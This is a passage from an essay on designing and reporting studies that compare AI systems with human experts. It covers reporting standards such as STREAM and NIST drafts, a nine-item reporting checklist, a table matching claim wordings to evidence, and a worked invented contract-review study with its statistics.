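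But someone who acts on cases with a 5% probability should expect 19 false alarms for every real one, and unnecessary safeguards waste resources. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If the probability that the monitoring is needed were only 5%, it would be justified only if missing a real case did at least 19 times as much harm as monitoring unnecessarily. Safeguards can also block legitimate work, since the virology skills that could help an attacker also help someone develop a vaccine. And after a dozen false alarms, people may ignore the next warning.

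The decision rule can also justify almost anything if there are no limits on how harmful people can assume each kind of error to be. Someone who considers a miss 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm should act at a probability of 0.1%, and no affordable test could bring the probability that low for a capable modern model. Safeguards would then apply to every new model, and there would be little point in testing. Supporters of precaution therefore need to defend their estimates of harm as carefully as developers need to defend their test results.

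Developers can also game a threshold while reporting every number correctly. A company that wants to avoid safeguards can compare its model with top specialists instead of typical ones, or test it without the tools that customers will use. A company that wants publicity can do the opposite and announce that its model outperforms experts at a dangerous task. To prevent both, someone other than the developer could choose the experts, the number of questions and the tools before the test begins.

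Larger tests would settle part of this argument. With 300 questions, both rules in the example above gave the right answer about 96% of the time, so it hardly mattered who had the burden of proof. The burden would still matter for models close to the threshold. If a model is truly only 2 points better than the experts, a one-sided test would need about 4,000 questions to have an 80% chance of showing it, and the developer will probably have to decide before that many questions are available.

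## What a report of such a claim should contain

A well-designed comparison is of little use to outsiders if the report gives only the scores. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that another team would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time, so a reader can't assume that a second team would get the same score.

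A comparison with experts needs the same details about the AI and as many again about the people.

### What existing standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, has the most detailed rules on comparing models with people. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and elsewhere published it in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts. It has 28 criteria, and a developer's report earns a point, half a point or nothing on each. A developer that compares its model with people has to report how much time those people had and what motivated them to do well, along with the details about experts mentioned earlier, such as their number and qualifications.

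STREAM's requirements for reporting uncertainty are weaker. A report must give an interval for the AI's score to meet the minimum, but it needs one for the human score only to earn full credit. No criterion covers an interval for the difference between the scores, which readers need most. In STREAM's invented examples of ideal reporting, a model scores 47.3% (95% interval 42.1 to 52.5) and 15 experts score 62% (51.7 to 72.3). If both scores come from the same test and their errors are independent, the experts lead by 14.7 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 26. That lead is statistically significant, but a reader who saw only the two separate intervals might conclude from their slight overlap that it could be chance.

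The criteria don't include a planned sample size either. They do require developers to state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability and whether they chose those scores before the test. This requirement serves much the same purpose as a margin. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so developers can satisfy every criterion with a badly flawed test, as long as they describe the flaws.

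In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who also co-wrote STREAM, checked how far developers already met it. They examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate STREAM, so the check measures ordinary practice rather than compliance with it. Of the 23 criteria counted, at least one company partly or fully met 16, and none met the other seven. For instance, no company provided an example question or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

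Each company met far fewer criteria on any single test than the three met together. Google met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria on a test, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23. On the Virology Capabilities Test, only Google gave labelled intervals, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. Readers of any one of these reports therefore couldn't judge whether the model's lead over virologists was larger than chance would produce.

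Adding human scores afterwards is hard because the experts may have taken the test in a different format from the model. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. But on the virology test, as they disclose, the experts had to pick out every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. o3 scored 59% on an early version of the easier format and 44% on the harder one, where virologists averaged 22%. Comparing o3's score on the easier format with the virologists' score on the harder one would give a lead of 37 points instead of 22.

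The check covered only three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were unusually detailed. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving, so the newest reports may be better.

Government guidance is broader but contains less about experts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The guide is voluntary and covers tests graded by software or another AI, from choosing a benchmark to analysing and reporting the results. (The mixed models described earlier come from a separate NIST publication, AI 800-3.) Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December.

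The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on that draft. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the European Union and Japan, completed the document in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as the network's first best-practice guidance. The network wants testers to report intervals or standard errors, use a power analysis where possible, and make sure any human baseline is "statistically robust".

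It also recommends that testers adjust prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. A study that needs 560 questions for that score would then need about 1,900 to 2,800 in total. The network adds that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages.

The network's advice explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of whether an AI can do specialised tasks at a professional level. Somebody who follows it will get a sound score for the AI but little help in deciding whether that score justifies a claim about professionals.

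Medicine has older and stricter rules. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. It requires researchers to report the version of the AI, how people used its output, and what errors it made. STARD-AI, from 2025, adds or changes 18 items in the checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, including items on the data and on possible bias against groups of patients. The general checklists that these two extend already cover planned sample size, confidence intervals and funding. A separate extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials covers the margin.

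STARD, a medical reporting checklist, is designed for studies that compare a test with the best available diagnosis, not with a doctor. A researcher who follows it for an AI and again for a group of doctors will publish how often each was right, but not how often only the AI was right or how often only the doctors were. Readers need those two counts to judge whether the difference is significant, as the triage results in Boston showed.

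Neither CONSORT-AI nor STARD-AI covers a study that gives doctors written cases and measures their scores with and without AI, unless the researchers assign the doctors at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts practices from clinical research, economics, psychology and software engineering for such experiments outside medicine. NIST opened a draft on similar studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November (SI is short for superintelligence). Both documents are about how much AI helps people, not whether it outperforms them.

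Little of this is binding. Many medical journals require authors to submit a completed checklist, but a company that announces results on its own website can ignore it. The closest thing to an obligation for AI developers is the European Union's code of practice. According to the network, the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that the test measures what it should and the result holds outside the test. Signing the code is voluntary, and these requirements don't specify how many experts or questions a comparison needs.

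### Nine items

Nine pieces of information would be enough for a reader to judge most claims that an AI outperforms human experts. Existing standards require several of them, but none of the standards described above requires all nine.

1. The five parts of the claim: the system and its version, the experts, the population of questions, the score and the margin. Changing any one of them can reverse the verdict.
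2. How the researchers chose the experts and the questions, how many experts they invited, and how many finished. The result applies to other people and questions only if the sample resembles them.
3. The reason for the margin, the planned sample size, and the date on which the researchers fixed both. Without a date, nobody can rule out that they chose the margin to suit the result, or stopped testing when the AI was ahead. Preregistration is the easiest way to prove the date.
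4. Every system, prompt, scoring rule and subgroup that the researchers tried. A correction for multiple tests is only as good as this count.
5. Paired results, with an interval for the difference that allows for the choice of both questions and experts. The four counts (both right, only the AI right, only the expert right, both wrong) take one line. Severe errors need their own count, because an average can hide them.
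6. Who graded the answers, whether they knew which came from the AI, how often they agreed, and how often they could guess the source. A shared preference for one side can create a lead that high agreement won't reveal.
7. What the researchers did to keep answers from reaching the AI, and what they found when they checked. A small leak can account for a small lead.
8. A data file with one row for each answer, identifying the question, the expert and the grade. Readers can then test a different margin or comparator themselves. If the questions are confidential or dangerous, the grades alone are still useful. For sensitive details, STREAM's solution is to show them to an independent body and publish its statement.
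9. Who paid for the study, and who could have stopped its publication. A developer's money doesn't make a result wrong, but unfavourable studies are easier to leave unpublished if the developer controls them.

Developers would probably object most to including the margin and the number of attempts, because both limit what they can announce after seeing the results.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

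Researchers who report all nine items can still overstate their conclusion in the title or abstract. The table lists the evidence each wording of the claim requires. Researchers must set the margins before they have the results.

| Wording | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Scored higher on this test" | Correct scores on the same questions | OpenAI's o1 against two physicians at triage |
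| "The study cannot tell which is better" | An interval that contains zero and extends past the margin on the AI's losing side | Cassi AI's system against superforecasters on market questions, with a margin of 0.01 |
| "Not worse by more than the margin" | The whole interval is above minus the margin | AI-supported mammogram reading in Sweden |
| "Equivalent within a stated margin" | The whole interval is within the margin in both directions | None of the studies described above |
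| "Outscores the average expert on questions of this kind" | The whole interval is above zero and allows for the choice of questions and experts | Probably AI persuaders against fundraising canvassers, in text chats |
| "Outscores the average expert by enough to matter" | The whole interval is above the margin | Probably Microsoft's system against individual generalists on published cases |
| "Outperforms experts at this work" | Better outcomes for patients or clients in the actual work, and enough cases to compare severe errors | None of the studies described above |

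"Expert-level" and "superhuman" are not in the table because they don't specify which experts, or which people, the AI was compared with. A writer who wants to use either term could use one of the table's wordings instead, which would remove the ambiguity without losing any meaning.

### An invented contract-review study

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that reviews supply contracts and flags clauses that could hurt the buyer. The company pays a university team to find out whether the tool does this better than lawyers. The team reports the following.

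| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Five parts | System: the tool's version of March 2026, with no human editing. Experts: the average commercial lawyer with at least five years' experience, working alone with legal databases but without AI. Questions: English-language supply contracts of 10 to 40 pages. Score: the share of acceptable reviews, meaning those that flag every serious problem and raise at most three false alarms. Margin: 8 percentage points |
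| Sampling | 300 contracts from 300 companies, drawn at random from a storage service's archive, 75 of each of four types. 200 lawyers invited at random from a professional register; 46 started and 40 finished, with 15 contracts each. Two lawyers reviewed each contract |
| Margin and planned size | Buyers said a lead below 8 points would not repay the cost of switching. About 270 contracts give 80% power for a lead of 8 points; the team planned 300 and published the plan in February |
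| Systems and tests tried | Six prompts, compared on 60 other contracts. One main test, plus one for each of the four contract types |
| Paired results | 600 pairs of reviews: both acceptable 354, only the AI's 114, only the lawyer's 72, neither 60. AI 78%, lawyers 71%, lead 7 points (95% interval 1.6 to 12.4). Missed a critical clause: AI 9 times, lawyers 6 times |
| Graders and blinding | Four other lawyers, two per review, with all reviews in the same format. Kappa 0.74. Graders guessed the source correctly 54% of the time, against 50% by chance |
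| Leakage | Confidential contracts signed after the model's training cutoff, no web search, and answer keys stored where the company could not read them |
| Item-level data | 600 rows with contract number, lawyer number and both grades; no contract texts |
| Funding | The company paid. The university controlled the analysis and could publish any result |

The AI reviewed each contract twice, so that each lawyer's review could have a separate AI review to match it. Treating the 600 pairs as independent would give an interval of 2.6 to 11.4, which is too narrow, because there were only 300 contracts and 40 lawyers. The team instead averaged the two differences for each contract. These averages had a standard deviation of 42 points, and the team estimated that lawyers' true accuracy varied by 8 points, so

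standard error = √(42² / 300 + 8² / 40) = 2.7 points

and the interval is 7 plus or minus 5.4.

The whole interval is above zero, so the AI outscores the average lawyer of this kind on contracts of this kind. But the interval extends both below and above 8 points, the smallest lead that would justify switching, so the study doesn't show whether the lead is large enough to justify switching or small enough to call the AI and the lawyers equivalent.

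Missed critical clauses are the main reason not to claim more. The AI missed a critical clause in 1.5% of its reviews, and the lawyers missed one in 1.0% of theirs. Even if the reviews were independent, the AI's true miss rate could be anywhere from 0.8 percentage points lower to 1.8 points higher than the lawyers'. If the observed rates were the true ones, a study would need about 7,700 reviews on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A buyer might care more about that difference than about the 7-point lead.

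The team is therefore entitled to publish this sentence:

> On English-language supply contracts, the March 2026 version of the tool produced an acceptable review 78% of the time, compared with 71% for commercial lawyers working alone without AI. The tool's lead was 7 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 12). The study was too small to show whether the tool or the lawyers miss critical clauses more often.

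A headline could shorten this to "AI tool outscores average lawyer on supply contracts". "AI beats lawyers at contract review" would be wrong in at least two ways, because the team tested only one type of contract and didn't follow what happened to the clients.

The company might prefer to advertise the result on the 75 software contracts, where the AI led by 12 points, with an interval of 2 to 22 and a p-value of 0.017. But the team tested four contract types, and the p-value is above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0125 for four tests. Because the report lists all four tests, readers can see why the result is a good reason for a second study of software contracts but not enough to claim that the AI outperforms experts on them.

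Even a complete report leaves some doubts, but it lets readers see them and decide how much they matter. Only 46 of 200 invited lawyers agreed to take part, and busy lawyers may review contracts better or worse than those with time for a study. Many lawyers now use AI at work, so the ban on AI may make the comparison unrealistic.

### Cost, scarce experts and obsolete models

The obvious objection is that a small company or a university may not have the money for the study. If each lawyer's review takes 90 minutes, each answer key two hours, and each grading 15 minutes, the study takes 900 hours of reviewing, 600 hours of writing keys and 600 hours of grading. At $200 an hour, the rate in one of STREAM's examples, that comes to $420,000.

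Almost all of that cost comes from running a large study rather than from reporting it fully. Any team that has run a comparison already knows which prompts it tried, who paid, and how often only the AI was right, and it can publish this in a few hours. The International Network considers it an open question which items testers with little money should put first. A reasonable order would start with the five parts of the claim, the paired counts and the list of attempts, because they cost almost nothing and can completely change a reader's conclusion.

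A smaller study is still worth publishing if its authors limit their claim. With 100 contracts and 10 lawyers, the cost falls to about $140,000 and the interval widens to roughly 10 points on either side. If the lead were again 7 points, the authors could write that the AI scored higher on these 100 contracts, but that the study was too small to show whether it would score higher on others.

Experts' time can be scarce even when money isn't, and researchers often use it inefficiently. Having only one lawyer review each contract would have saved 450 hours of lawyers' time and widened the interval only from 5.4 to 6.7 points on either side. Developers can also share a study's expert reviews and answer keys. Testing another AI tool on the same contracts then requires only grading its 600 reviews, which takes 300 hours and costs $60,000. If five companies shared the expert reviews and answer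 keys, each would pay about $132,000 instead of $420,000.

Some fields may have only a handful of experts in the world, so the sample will be small however the study is designed. If researchers can test only five experts, they can limit the claim to those five. If even that is impossible, STREAM lets developers explain why and use another point of comparison, such as scores that a panel of specialists has agreed would be worrying.

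The objection about speed is harder to answer, because a developer may replace a model several times before a year-long study ends, and buyers want to know about the current version. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners who run trials of people working with AI. The solutions it describes include standard libraries of tasks and testing systems with numbered versions, which let researchers repeat a study without starting again.

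In the contract study, the team could reuse the lawyers' reviews, which will go out of date much more slowly than the AI, and test each new version in a few weeks for $60,000. It would have to give the graders some of the lawyers' old reviews mixed in with the new ones, to check that the graders had not become more lenient. It would also have to replace some of the contracts each time and pay lawyers to review the replacements. Otherwise the company would eventually tune its tool to those 300 contracts, and the best of many versions would look better than it was.

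This shortcut doesn't work when the claim is about people using the AI. In the Kenyan trial, for example, clinical officers often ignored good advice, and stored records can't show whether they would ignore a newer model's advice too. A clinic that wants to use the newer model has to decide how much of the old result still applies. It can do that better if the researchers reported the version they tested, how often staff followed its advice, and which errors remained.
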